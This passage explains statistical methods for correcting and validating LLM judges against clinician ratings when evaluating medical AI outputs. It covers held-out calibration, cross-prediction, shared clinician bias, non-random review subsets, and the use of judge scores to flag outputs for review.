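It is a mistake to tune the judge on the same ratings that are later used to correct it. Tuning includes adjusting the prompt until the judge agrees with the clinicians, and using their ratings as examples. In the extreme case, a judge that had memorised the physicians' 40 verdicts would match all of them. The estimated gap would then be zero, with no apparent uncertainty, even if the judge was still too lenient with new drafts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the correction.

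The simplest solution is to tune the judge on one set of clinician ratings and measure its gap from clinicians on another. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had physicians rate reports on 110 cases to calibrate a judge, which then scored 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. To correct the judge's average on those 3,040 reports, physicians would also have to score a random sample of them. A team with too few ratings to set some aside can use cross-prediction, a method from Zrnic (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. The team divides the ratings into, say, five parts, tunes the judge on four and measures the gap on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once.

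The correction also can't remove a bias the clinicians share, because it moves the judge's average towards theirs. The Rwandan clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family. If that preference reflected prejudice rather than better answers, the corrected scores would reproduce it.

The same limit applies to strictness. In the earlier example of three doctors scoring the same 100 outputs, a judge with a correlation of 0.7 would lower the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.4 percentage points, because the judge can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of doctors.

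The correction fails too if clinicians score a subset that isn't random. Afrasyab's 50 replies show how large the error can be:

| Judges who approved the reply | Replies | Rejected by clinician O | Rejected by clinician G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 31 | 8 | 5 |
| Two or three | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| One or none | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a reply passes if at least two judges approve it. The judges then pass 41 of the 50 replies (82%) and O passes 26 (52%), so the judges' pass rate is 30 points too high. If O had read only the ten replies that exactly two or three judges approved, the judges would have passed all ten and O two, a gap of 80 points. Subtracting that gap from the judges' 82% would have given a "corrected" pass rate of 2%.

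Some judges favour answers from the model they are built on, so a team comparing several models has to estimate the gap separately for each model, using a random subset of its outputs, as it would with junior reviewers.

### Flagging outputs for clinicians to read

Clinicians can also use the judges' scores to decide which outputs to read first. If O had read only the 19 replies that at least one judge rejected, O would have found 16 of the 24 replies that O considered inappropriate. That is nearly twice the about nine expected in 19 replies chosen at random. O would have missed the other eight, a third of the total, because all four judges approved them. The result is similar for G, who would have found ten of 15.

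Rouillard and colleagues used a jury's scores to look for doctors' mistakes. The jury scored several models' diagnoses as if the ward's diagnosis were correct. Specialists then reviewed 300 cases, 54% of which were chosen because all the models had scored badly. The specialists were more likely to disagree with the ward when the jury's safety score was lower. They disagreed in 137 cases (46%), but the selection of doubtful cases inflated this rate.

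Asking model judges to flag their own uncertainty seems less promising. In the German study, physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the typical physician declined 14% of the time on the hardest questions. Seven of the nine model judges declined at most about 0.5% of the time overall, and two of the best never declined. A low score or disagreement between judges is a more useful flag.

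A panel with time for 60 readings might spend 40 on a random sample and 20 on flagged outputs. It would use the random sample to correct the judge's average and to estimate how often clinicians reject outputs that the judge passed. It would use the flagged outputs only to find errors. For flagging, a judge that is somewhat too harsh is better than one that is too lenient, because a false alarm takes a clinician about ten minutes to review, while a dangerous summary that the judge passes may go unread.
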